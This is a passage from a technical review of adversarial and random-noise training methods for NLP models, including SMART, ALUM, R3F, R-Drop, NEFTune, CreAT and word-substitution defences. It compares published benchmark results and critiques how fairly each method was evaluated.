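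| SNLI | 5,493 | 78.1% | 85.2% | 86.0% |
| SNLI | 54,936 | 86.7% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| SNLI | 549,367 | 91.0% | 91.5% | 91.6% |
| SciTail | 23 | 51.2% | 81.9% | 82.3% |
| SciTail | 235 | 82.2% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| SciTail | 2,359 | 90.5% | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| SciTail | 23,596 | 94.3% | 95.8% | 96.1% |

Nearly all the improvement with few examples comes from multi-task training, which had already trained the network on the same kind of task with MNLI and RTE. SMART adds a further 0.1 to 0.8 points. The experiment did not include SMART alone on the small samples. On the full training sets, SMART without multi-task training raised test accuracy from 90.8% to 91.1% on SNLI and from 92.0% to 93.2% on SciTail.

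### ALUM: the same idea in pre-training

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the smoothness penalty from fine-tuning to pre-training. Their method, ALUM, minimises

E [ L( f(x; θ), y ) + α max over δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), f(x; θ) ) ].

In pre-training, y is the hidden word that the network is trained to predict. The second term measures how far a perturbation moves the network's prediction away from its prediction on clean text. The radius is again 0.00001, and there is one ascent step. The weight α is 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning.

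Liu and colleagues found that this penalty worked better than a loss on the correct label, especially where labels may be noisy. For example, several words could often fill in for a missing word, but a label loss would train the network to predict only one. They dropped the proximal step, which they describe as computationally heavy, because training normally first and adding the penalty later made it largely unnecessary.

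The main experiment pre-trained BERT-base on Wikipedia for a million steps, applying the penalty in the second half. Because ALUM's steps take longer, a control model was trained normally for 1.6 million steps, which took about the same time. All three models were then fine-tuned in the ordinary way. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and version 2.0 includes some with no answer in the passage.

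| Pre-training | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI (matched / mismatched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 / 84.4 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 / 84.8 |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 / 86.1 |

Longer training explains nearly half of ALUM's gain on SQuAD 1.1 and a smaller part of it on the other tests. The rest of the gain is good evidence that the penalty helps, because the control trained for as long as ALUM. ALUM also beat the million-step model by 0.8 to 2.3 F1 points on three datasets for finding gene and disease names in biomedical text, but that comparison does not include the longer-trained control.

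Liu and colleagues then continued the pre-training of RoBERTa-large for another 100,000 steps. Ordinary training barely changed accuracy, which went from 90.2% to 90.3% on MNLI and from 96.4% to 96.3% on SST-2. With ALUM, accuracy reached 90.9% on MNLI and 96.6% on SST-2, but RTE rose only from 86.6% to 87.3%, and STS-B fell from 92.4 to 92.1. The gains are smaller than SMART's on most tasks, but they are averages over five runs, and fine-tuning takes no more compute than usual.

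Adding SMART in fine-tuning further increased test accuracy, from 93.0% to 93.4% on SNLI and from 96.3% to 96.8% on SciTail. Pereira, Liu and colleagues, an overlapping group, later directed the adversarial steps to where the model makes the most mistakes. In *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, they report significantly higher accuracy on GLUE than with standard adversarial training.

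### Examples written to fool models

Both groups measured robustness with fixed sets of difficult examples rather than by attacking their own models. One such set is ANLI, which consists of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model. The writing took place in three rounds. Between rounds, the creators added the new examples to the training data and trained a stronger model for the writers to fool. The table gives test accuracy for RoBERTa-large after fine-tuning on ANLI and three similar datasets.

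| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 53.7% |
| SMART | 72.4% | 49.8% | 50.3% | 57.1% |
| ALUM | 72.3% | 52.1% | 48.4% | 57.0% |

The size of the gain depends on which baseline is correct. Liu and colleagues treat the scores in the first row as development scores and give RoBERTa's test accuracy as 49.7%, so they report an improvement of 7.3 points. Jiang and colleagues list the same scores as test results but still claim a 7.4-point improvement in the text. Even the overall score of 53.7% in that row looks too low. The three rounds have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 test examples, and weighting the round scores by these numbers reproduces the overall scores for SMART and ALUM but gives 55.0% for the ordinary model. The true gain is probably two or three points, and it comes from the later rounds, since both methods did slightly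 worse than the ordinary model on the first.

SMART helped more when the model was trained on ANLI alone, raising test accuracy from 51.9% to 56.9%. The comparison of ALUM with BERT-base is more reliable because Liu and colleagues ran all the models themselves. On the ANLI test set, the longer-trained control scored 47.8% and ALUM scored 50.1%.

ALUM also did better on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage. With BERT-base, the F1 score on the harder version was 56.2 for the control and 60.4 for ALUM, a bigger gain than on ordinary SQuAD. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending from four difficult options, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 44.0%. With RoBERTa-large, HellaSwag test accuracy rose only from 85.2% to 85.6%.

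None of these sets shows what an attacker could do to a model trained with SMART, because nobody chose the examples to attack that model. AdvGLUE, a benchmark introduced by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial GLUE*, comes somewhat closer. It applies 14 attack methods, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, to five GLUE tasks. Human checks removed about 90% of the altered texts because their meaning had changed or they misled the annotators too.

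Wang and colleagues tested both SMART and FreeLB and found only incremental gains. Every model they tested, with every training method, was far less accurate on the benchmark than on ordinary text. The automatically generated examples had to fool BERT and RoBERTa to be included, which puts defended RoBERTa models at a disadvantage. But a model with a defence that worked well against word substitution should still have classified many of them correctly.

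## R3F and NEFTune: replacing the adversary with random noise

Most of the extra computation in FreeLB and SMART goes into searching for an adversarial perturbation. If random noise worked equally well, the search would be unnecessary. In the 2017 experiments with LSTMs, random noise produced about two fifths as much gain as virtual adversarial training. R3F, from 2020, replaces SMART's adversarial perturbation with random noise, and NEFTune, from 2023, adds noise to the embeddings of a large language model while it learns to follow instructions.

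### R3F: SMART's penalty without the search

Aghajanyan and colleagues kept SMART's penalty on changes in the output but removed the ascent step and the proximal term. R3F minimises

L(θ) + λ KL_S( f(x; θ), f(x + z; θ) ),

where KL_S is SMART's symmetrised KL divergence and z is random noise. The entries of z come either from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.00001 or from a uniform distribution between −0.00001 and 0.00001.

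A variant called R4F also limits how much the final classification layer can amplify a change in the encoder's output. It divides each weight matrix in that layer by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

Aghajanyan and colleagues count a backward pass as twice the work of a forward pass. An ordinary update then takes 3 units of computation, R3F takes 4, and FreeLB and SMART take 6 with one ascent step. The figure for R3F is probably too low, because its penalty depends on two forward passes and the backward pass has to cover both unless the software treats one of the outputs as fixed. SMART has the same double backward pass on top of its search, so R3F still needs less computation than SMART.

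### Results beside SMART and FreeLB

Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on GLUE tasks with ten random seeds per method. They also ran a stronger baseline that trains for longer and uses an optimiser correction that many fine-tuning runs omit. The table gives development scores, and the FreeLB and SMART figures come from those methods' own papers.

| Task | Ordinary (median) | Stronger baseline (median) | R3F (median) | R3F (best of ten) | FreeLB (median of five) | SMART (published) |
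|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 90.2 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MRPC | 84.4 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 89.2 |
| CoLA | 66.2 | 68.4 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 96.9 |

The paper's headline comparison uses R3F's best runs, which match or beat both adversarial methods on all four tasks, but the FreeLB figures are medians. By median, FreeLB leads on MRPC, CoLA and SST-2, and R3F leads only on MNLI. On SST-2, R3F's median is slightly below that of ordinary fine-tuning. On RTE, training with noise reached about 88.5%, close to FreeLB's 88.1% but well below SMART's 92.0%, which may have come from a better starting model.

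Aghajanyan and colleagues also ran SMART themselves. Its median score was 90.85 on MNLI, where R3F scored 91.10, and 96.6 on SST-2, where R3F scored 96.2. These differences are small and in opposite directions, so they don't suggest that the search helps, at least when the perturbation is this tiny.

The stronger baseline accounts for about 70% of R3F's median gain over ordinary fine-tuning on MRPC and half of the gain on CoLA. Comparing a new method with a poorly tuned baseline overstates the method's benefit, because better settings alone would have produced some of the improvement.

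Because R3F takes relatively little compute, Aghajanyan and colleagues could also use it for summarisation. They measured performance with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. The score of BART, a pre-trained model that generates text, rose from 44.16 to 44.38 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and from 24.19 to 30.31 on Reddit posts. To test transfer between languages, they fine-tuned a multilingual model on English and evaluated it in 15 languages. Average accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.2% with R3F and 81.4% with R4F, although accuracy in Swahili fell by more than a point. Neither experiment included an adversarial method.

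### Representational collapse

Aghajanyan and colleagues explain the gains in terms of what they call representational collapse. A pre-trained encoder's output vectors contain information useful for many tasks, and fine-tuning on one task may destroy what that task doesn't need. The distance between the old and new vectors is a poor measure of this loss, because adding a constant to every vector changes the distance without removing any information.

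They used probes instead. After fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2, they froze the encoder and trained a single linear layer on its outputs for each of six other GLUE tasks. If a probe does well, the encoder's outputs still contain the information that task needs. The probes did worst after ordinary fine-tuning and best after R3F or R4F, with SMART in between.

In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a model on SST-2 and then on QNLI, QQP and RTE in turn, probing it for SST-2 after each stage. Probe accuracy dropped with ordinary fine-tuning but changed much less with their methods. When they repeated the sequence three times, R4F again preserved more accuracy than the stronger baseline.

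These results show that R3F and R4F preserve general information better, but not that this causes their higher scores on the fine-tuning task. A film review classifier could lose all its ability to recognise paraphrases and still classify reviews well. The explanation is more convincing for the multilingual test, where the model has to retain what it learned about the other languages in pre-training.

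*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) used R3F as a baseline and left out FreeLB and SMART because R3F had outperformed both. The medians above only weakly support that decision.

### R-Drop: a penalty with no input noise

It is surprising that R3F's noise has any effect. For the logistic classifier from the background section, SMART's worst-case penalty was 0.0203 when each coordinate could change by 0.1, while uniform noise with the same limit gives an average penalty of about 0.0036. The gap grows with the number of coordinates, so for a 25-token sentence in RoBERTa-large with two classes, the random penalty should be tens of thousands of times smaller than the adversarial one. Yet R3F used weights λ between 0.1 and 5, much like SMART's, and got similar results.

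As with SMART, different dropout masks in the two passes are a likely explanation. The R3F experiments used a dropout rate of 0.1, which changes the output far more than noise of 0.00001 could, so the penalty may mostly measure the effect of dropout.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, penalise exactly this effect. They pass the same unaltered text through the network twice with different masks, which gives two predictions, p₁ and p₂. The loss for an example with label y is

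−log p₁(y) − log p₂(y) + (α/2) ( KL[p₁‖p₂] + KL[p₂‖p₁] ),

where α sets the weight of the penalty. Their aim was to reduce the mismatch between training with dropout and testing without it.

R-Drop raised RoBERTa-large's average over eight GLUE tasks from 88.93 to 89.73 and BERT-base's from 82.85 to 84.06. With RoBERTa-large, it scored 90.9 on MNLI, 91.4 on MRPC, 70.0 on CoLA and 96.9 on SST-2, all within 0.7 points of R3F's medians. On CNN/Daily Mail summarisation, its ROUGE-1 score was 44.51, compared with R3F's 44.38.

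Liang and colleagues tuned α for each setting and took the RoBERTa baseline from its original paper, so the exact gain is uncertain. Each R-Drop update also processes twice as many inputs. To check whether this alone could explain the improvement, they trained a translation model with doubled batches and no penalty, and R-Drop did much better. A penalty on unstable outputs therefore seems enough to produce most of R3F's gain without perturbing the embeddings.

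### NEFTune: noise during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on pairs of instructions and responses. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, add fresh random noise to the embeddings at every step and otherwise train as usual, with no penalty and no extra passes. For a text of L tokens with d numbers per embedding, the perturbed embeddings are

X′ = X + (α / √(Ld)) u,

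where each entry of u is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The noise for the whole text has a typical length of α/√3 however many tokens there are, so each token in a long text receives less noise than each token in a short one.

Jain and colleagues took this scaling rule from FreeLB and related work. The formula is the same as for FreeLB's random starting point, with α in place of the radius ε. FreeLB with K = 1 reduces to NEFTune, because the only parameter gradient then comes from the random start. Jain and colleagues set α to 5, 10 or 15, while FreeLB's radius on SST-2 was 0.6, though different models' embeddings may be on different scales. Even at α = 15, the noise did not move any token in a sample of 5,200 training texts closer to another token's embedding than to its own.

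Their main test was AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with an answer from an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. The table shows results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters after training on four instruction datasets.

| Training data | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, NEFTune | Answer length, ordinary | Answer length, NEFTune |
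|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.79% | 64.69% | 375 characters | 1,062 characters |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.34% | 79.60% | 864 | 1,403 |
| ShareGPT | 68.74% | 76.28% | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.00% | 70.61% | 1,101 | 1,694 |

NEFTune's well-known gain of 35 points on Alpaca was measured with GPT-4 as the judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the gain was about 14 points, from a win rate of 48.26% to 62.55%.

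NEFTune hardly changed scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Of the paper's tests, these are the most similar to text classification, so its results are not evidence that noise makes a model more accurate.

### How much of the gain is length?

NEFTune's answers were longer on every dataset, nearly three times as long on Alpaca. Both people and language models tend to prefer longer answers, so length might explain NEFTune's higher win rates. Jain and colleagues tested this explanation on an earlier Llama model trained on Alpaca, which had a win rate of 32.36% without noise and 61.99% with NEFTune. Preventing the model trained without noise from stopping early made its answers as long as NEFTune's but raised its win rate only to 38.58%. Asking it for "a long and comprehensive response" produced about half of NEFTune's gain, with a win rate of 48.01%,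 even though these answers averaged only 621 characters.

So forcing the model to write longer answers is not enough, but changing the prompt can produce a good part of the gain. The longer answers were barely more repetitive than the short ones. Jain and colleagues suggest that noise stops the model from copying the style of its training data, including its short answers. In support of this, the NEFTune model had a higher loss on the Alpaca training data, a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct, and less word-for-word overlap with the training responses.

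In a small human study, some of the paper's authors compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each answer. They preferred NEFTune in 88 cases and the ordinary model in 30, with 22 draws, a win rate of 74.6% excluding draws. GPT-4's judgements on the same kind of comparison gave 92.8%, which suggests that they overstate the improvement.

The paper also compares NEFTune directly with FreeLB, using the earlier Llama model trained on Evol-Instruct. With ChatGPT as the judge, the win rate was 62.30% for ordinary training, 63.48% for FreeLB after tuning and 67.45% for NEFTune. NEFTune's 4-point lead over FreeLB is suggestive at best, because each figure comes from a single training run and Jain and colleagues generally chose NEFTune's noise level by its AlpacaEval score. With 805 instructions, chance alone also gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.7 points.

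### Replications of NEFTune

Other groups have found smaller gains. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, trained the same size of Llama 2 on seven datasets with and without NEFTune. AlpacaEval win rates rose on six of the seven. The changes ranged from −2.55 to +10.07 points and averaged about 3, compared with 15 in the original paper. The average score over 18 conventional language tasks changed by between −0.74 and +0.75 points.

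Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, also found that the effect depends on the dataset. In some settings NEFTune added no more than 0.32 points on a later version of AlpacaEval, and it did not consistently help on MT-Bench, another test of conversation. Their largest improvement, from 3.16% to 7.88%, combined NEFTune with rewritten training responses, so it cannot be attributed to the noise alone. They also found that training only on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses produced a model whose answers GPT-4 preferred to those of a model trained on all 52,000.

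NEFTune takes almost no effort to try, and it spread quickly. Hugging Face built it into TRL, its library for training language models, as *Baichuan2-Sum* (2024) notes. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) uses it to train a model to find companies, dates and sums of money in financial text, citing the AlpacaEval results. But a judge's preference for fuller answers is weak evidence that NEFTune helps with a task where the answers are short and either right or wrong.

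*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) added errors to the training data, rather than noise to the embeddings, for GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama 2. Typing and grammatical errors occasionally helped a little, while wrong labels hurt performance most.

### CreAT: the case for keeping the adversary

In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether the gains from adversarial training come from the adversarial examples or from noise alone. They first fine-tuned BERT-base with PGD on four tasks. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on MNLI and 1.2 on SST-2, but fell by 3.4 on HellaSwag.

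They then measured how far each perturbation moved the encoder's output vectors. On MNLI and SST-2, adversarial perturbations moved the vectors much further than random ones. On HellaSwag, adversarial perturbations moved the vectors no further than random noise, even though they raised the loss more. Wu and colleagues concluded that the attack worked mainly against the small classification layer, so the encoder learned little from it.

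Their method, CreAT, adds a second goal to the search. It looks for

δ* = argmax over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of { D( y, f(x + δ) ) − τ S( h(x), h(x + δ) ) },

where D is the loss on the correct label, h is the encoder's output, S is cosine similarity and τ sets the weight of the second goal. The perturbation must therefore raise the loss and also change the contextual representation, which is the vector the encoder computes for each token from the whole text. With τ = 0, the search is ordinary PGD. Training minimises the average of the losses on the clean and perturbed embeddings.

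The table gives the comparison with random noise, with results averaged over three runs. DREAM consists of questions about dialogues, and in AlphaNLI the model picks the better of two explanations for a pair of events.

| Perturbation | MNLI | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Random | 84.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 85.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |
| CreAT without the label loss | 83.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
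| CreAT | 85.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 |

Wu and colleagues write that adversarial perturbations beat random ones on all three tasks, but the two tied on AlphaNLI, and the 0.4-point lead on DREAM is smaller than the usual variation between runs. The strongest evidence for adversarial perturbations comes from MNLI, where random noise gave no gain, PGD gave a gain of 0.9 points, and results vary little between seeds.

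CreAT itself does clearly better than random noise on all three tasks, but their explanation is incomplete. When the search changed only the representation and ignored the label, accuracy on MNLI fell below that of ordinary fine-tuning, so moving the encoder's output is evidently not enough.

In a wider comparison, CreAT raised BERT's average over five harder tasks from 56.3 to 58.3. FreeLB's reported average is 56.4, but its five scores average 56.0, slightly below BERT's. SMART averaged 56.2. On RACE, which consists of reading-comprehension questions from school exams, FreeLB and SMART each lowered accuracy by at least two points, while CreAT raised it from 65.3% to 68.0%. The benefits of FreeLB and SMART on GLUE therefore don't extend to every kind of task.

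The random control also has a weakness. Wu and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.1 for all the adversarial methods and apparently for random noise, which may need a much larger radius to have any effect. The experiment shows that direction matters at a radius of 0.1, but not that noise at its best setting would do worse than the adversarial methods.

CreAT also improved results on AdvGLUE, the benchmark of attacked text. After 100,000 further steps of pre-training, BERT-base averaged 39.1% with CreAT and 36.4% without it. This test did not include a model trained with random noise, and the R3F and NEFTune papers report no attacks on their models. Their results are for ordinary text, so random noise might still be a poor defence against attacks.

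### What a fair comparison needs

An equal-compute comparison gives ordinary fine-tuning the time that the adversarial search would have taken. This extra time can matter a great deal. In the ALUM experiments, longer ordinary pre-training accounted for nearly half of the gain on one task. An R-Drop run would be a useful second control because it has the output penalty and the extra pass but no perturbation.

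Equal tuning means trying the same number of settings for each method and choosing among them on data not used for the final score. The noise radius needs its own search because the best radius for an adversary is unlikely to be best for random noise. The methods should also handle dropout masks the same way, because reusing the mask accounted for about half of FreeLB's gain on CoLA.

The number of seeds needed depends on the task. In the FreeLB experiments, scores on RTE had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between seeds. With five seeds per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and reliably detecting a difference of half a point would take more than 40 seeds per method. On MNLI, where the standard deviation is 0.2 points or less, five are enough. Reporting only the best run exaggerates a method's performance, because the best of ten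 runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

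## Training on substituted words, compared with training on perturbed embeddings

Word-level training, the alternative to perturbing embeddings, needs altered texts. An attack such as TextFooler can generate them from the training data, but TextFooler is slow because it queries the classifier many times. Researchers have therefore built faster attacks for training, and methods that cover all of a word's synonyms at once without generating the texts.

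### A2T: an attack cheap enough to train on

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, sped up TextFooler to make A2T, short for "Attacking to Training". Instead of deleting each word in turn to find the important ones, A2T ranks them all with a single backward pass, using

I(xᵢ) = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖₁,

where eᵢ is the embedding of word xᵢ and the norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. A word ranks high if a small change to its embedding would change the loss L a lot. A2T replaces words in this order with neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler also uses. It checks sentence similarity with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT that needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's sentence encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

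A2T begins with one epoch of ordinary training. Before each of the next three epochs, it attacks training texts in random order until it has successful adversarial examples equal to 20% of the training set. The classifier then trains on both the original and the altered texts, with each altered text keeping the label of its original. Raising the share above 20% did not make the model more robust on IMDB.

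Yoo and Qi also tried a variant, A2T-MLM, that takes its replacement words from BERT's predictions for a hidden word. The table gives their results for BERT.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy: ordinary | A2T | A2T-MLM | TextFooler success: ordinary | A2T | A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.97% | 94.49% | 93.05% | 85.0% | 66.0% | 88.2% |
| MR | 85.40% | 85.61% | 83.80% | 91.6% | 90.6% | 89.0% |
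| Yelp | 96.34% | 96.68% | 95.85% | 55.9% | 57.9% | 67.7% |
| SNLI | 90.29% | 90.16% | 87.87% | 97.5% | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A2T slightly raised clean accuracy on all three review datasets, but it gave substantial protection against TextFooler only on IMDB. Even there, the A2T model handled existing adversarial examples much better than new ones. It correctly classified 94% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled ordinary BERT, but a new TextFooler attack on the A2T model still succeeded 66% of the time.

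A2T-MLM lowered clean accuracy on every dataset. Yoo and Qi suspect that the replacement words BERT predicts often change the meaning of the text, so the classifier trains on wrong labels. Two results support this explanation. The drop in accuracy was largest on SNLI, where the label depends on exact meaning. On IMDB, ordinarily trained RoBERTa, which is more accurate than BERT, looked more vulnerable to the A2T-MLM attack (81.5% success, against 76.6% for BERT) but less vulnerable to A2T (34.3% against 42.9%). This fits their explanation because a more accurate classifier should change its answer more often when the meaning has changed.

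### Searching among the synonyms: ASCC and DNE

FreeLB searches a ball around the embeddings. Another region that a gradient search can move through is the convex hull of a word and its synonyms, which contains every weighted average of their embeddings:

v = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, with wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1.

The logistic classifier from the background section, with weights (2, −1), shows why the shape of the region used for training matters. Suppose a one-word text has the embedding (0.5, 0.2) and its two allowed substitutes have the embeddings (0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5). The logits of the three words are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, so an attacker can lower the logit only to 0.5. The convex hull is the triangle between the three points, and its lowest logit is also 0.5. A ball around the original word needs a radius of 0.316 to include both substitutes, and its lowest logit is 0.09. Training on the ball would therefore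 prepare the classifier for a much lower logit than any allowed substitution can produce.

In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) projected real word vectors onto a plane and compared the convex hull of a word's substitutes with the smallest ball containing them. On average, the hull covered 8.4% of the ball's area.

Their method, ASCC, searches the hull by adjusting the weights wⱼ. A softmax keeps the weights positive and their sum at 1, so the search needs no projection. Most points in the hull are mixtures of several words, which an attacker cannot type, so ASCC penalises the entropy of the weights, −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ, to push the search towards single words. An even mixture of two words has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.10 for a mixture of 98% and 2%. Training then adds a KL penalty on the change in the prediction, much as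 SMART does. For a convolutional network on IMDB, the entropy term raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

Dong and colleagues found that on IMDB, ASCC raised an LSTM's accuracy under a genetic attack from 1.0% to 79.0% but lowered its clean accuracy from 88.5% to 82.5%. For BERT, accuracy under attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, lower than that of the LSTM trained with ASCC. Perturbing the LSTM's embeddings within a ball, as Miyato and colleagues did, gave 84.6% clean accuracy but only 20.1% under attack at the best radius tried.

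*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) had already used the same hull in a method called DNE. DNE draws random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which can favour points close to a real word, then adjusts them by gradient steps to raise the loss. It includes synonyms of synonyms at lower weight, because an attacker may have swapped the word before the classifier sees it. At test time, DNE classifies 16 random points from the hull and combines the predictions.

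On IMDB, DNE raised the LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack from 0.0% to 77.2%, and clean accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 88.2%. With BERT on SNLI, accuracy under attack rose from 19.9% to 61.6% and clean accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.3%.

As a control, Zhou and colleagues also replaced words with randomly chosen synonyms in both training and testing. The LSTM's accuracy was 89.7% on clean text but only 8.1% under attack. In a separate test, removing the gradient search from DNE raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points but cut accuracy under attack by 34.6 points. In several experiments, random noise did about as well as adversarial perturbations on clean accuracy, but it is a poor substitute for them in defending against attacks.

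### Certified training

A2T, ASCC and DNE can only be tested against known attacks, and a stronger search might still succeed. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers whose robustness can be proved. Their method finds the smallest and largest value of each embedding coordinate among a word's allowed substitutes, and these ranges define a box. In the example above, the first coordinate runs from 0.3 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.5. The lowest possible logit in this box is 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is positive, so no allowed substitution can change the prediction.

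The bound is cautious because it comes from the corner (0.3, 0.5), where there is no word. The true worst case is 0.5. In a deeper network, a technique called interval bound propagation computes the range of each layer's outputs from the ranges of the layer before. At the end it gives an upper bound U on the loss over all combinations of substitutes. Training minimises

(1 − κ) L + κ U,

where κ sets the weight of the guarantee. The median IMDB review has 10³¹ allowed versions, and this calculation covers them all without listing them.

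For 74.2% of the test reviews, the best model, a convolutional network, was guaranteed to classify every allowed version correctly. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0%, so the guarantee is nearly as high as it could be. An ordinary network had 7.9% accuracy under the same attack, and one trained with four randomly altered copies of each review had 35.2%.

Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% on IMDB, and from 83% to 79% for a simpler model on SNLI. Jia and colleagues found that the certified IMDB model got only 86% of its own training reviews right. It was underfitting, whereas FreeLB and SMART were meant to reduce overfitting. Each epoch also took two to four times as long as usual.

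The guarantee covers only the listed substitutes, at most eight near neighbours per word, while TextFooler considers up to 50. Giving all similar words the same embedding would be simpler, but chains of neighbours can connect words with very different meanings. When Jia and colleagues grouped words this way, one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

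Depth also limits this approach because the bounds loosen at every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they became too loose to use for BERT. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of examples on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp.

### Eight ways of training BERT

Altinisik and colleagues compared word-level and embedding-space training. They trained BERT in eight ways on each of two datasets, IMDB and MR, and tested every model on the test set from its own dataset, on Yelp reviews and under four attacks.

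Three of the methods, A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack, train on word substitutions. Two perturb the embeddings, one using PGD with three ascent steps and the other a smoothness penalty similar to SMART's. Another two add altered texts without an adversary. SSMBA masks some words and uses a language model to replace them, and back-translation makes paraphrases as Xie and colleagues did. The eighth model was trained normally.

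| Training | IMDB | IMDB model on Yelp | MR | MR model on Yelp | Minutes to train on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 91.24% | 85.27% | 87.06% | 79 |
| SSMBA | 93.49% | 91.17% | 85.24% | 87.72% | 113 |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 91.50% | 84.96% | 87.77% | 210 |
| A2T | 92.59% | 89.97% | 83.58% | 83.62% | 1,600 |
| A2T-MLM | 92.70% | 89.15% | 83.90% | 81.79% | 1,494 |
| BERT-Attack | 92.63% | 90.04% | 84.61% | 80.41% | 1,495 |
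| Smoothness penalty | 93.24% | 92.09% | 86.49% | 81.80% | 163 |
| Embedding PGD | 93.80% | 92.11% | 86.59% | 88.16% | 158 |

Embedding PGD has the highest accuracy in all four tests and takes twice as long as ordinary training. The word-level methods take about 20 times as long and lose accuracy in every test. The differences are small on test sets from the training domain, where PGD's gain is 78 reviews out of 25,000 on IMDB and about 14 sentences out of roughly 1,000 on MR. The differences on Yelp are larger, especially for the models trained on MR, where A2T loses 3.4 points and BERT-Attack loses 6.7. The smoothness penalty, an exception among the embedding methods, does well on MR but falls to 81.80% on Yelp, more than five points below ordinary training.

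The attack success rates on IMDB don't divide so neatly.

| Training | TextFooler | A2T | BAE | PSO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 59.5% | 68.8% | 46.4% | 63.8% |
| SSMBA | 81.3% | 59.2% | 61.5% | 41.8% | 61.0% |
| Back-translation | 45.9% | 36.4% | 41.4% | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| A2T | 86.5% | 51.1% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 59.5% |
| A2T-MLM | 65.3% | 43.7% | 52.5% | 35.4% | 49.2% |
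| BERT-Attack | 72.8% | 49.4% | 57.9% | 30.2% | 52.6% |
| Smoothness penalty | 91.5% | 56.9% | 66.5% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| Embedding PGD | 94.7% | 43.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 66.2% |

PSO is a word-substitution attack that takes its candidates from HowNet, a dictionary of word meanings. Embedding PGD made BERT more vulnerable to TextFooler and PSO but less vulnerable to A2T and BAE. On both IMDB and MR, it protected against the A2T attack better than A2T training did. A2T training also made BERT more vulnerable to TextFooler on IMDB. The best defence on IMDB was back-translation, which uses no adversary. Altinisik and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reviews, which lets the translator produce varied versions. On MR's single sentences, back-translation only matched the word-level methods, with an average success rate of 56.5%.

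Embedding PGD used a radius of only 0.003, so its lack of protection against TextFooler is unsurprising, as it would be for SMART, but the small radius doesn't explain why the model became more vulnerable. Training on perturbed embeddings doesn't always have this effect. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) includes a table in which FreeLB raises BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 10.3% to 29.0%.

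### Do wrong labels explain the lost accuracy?

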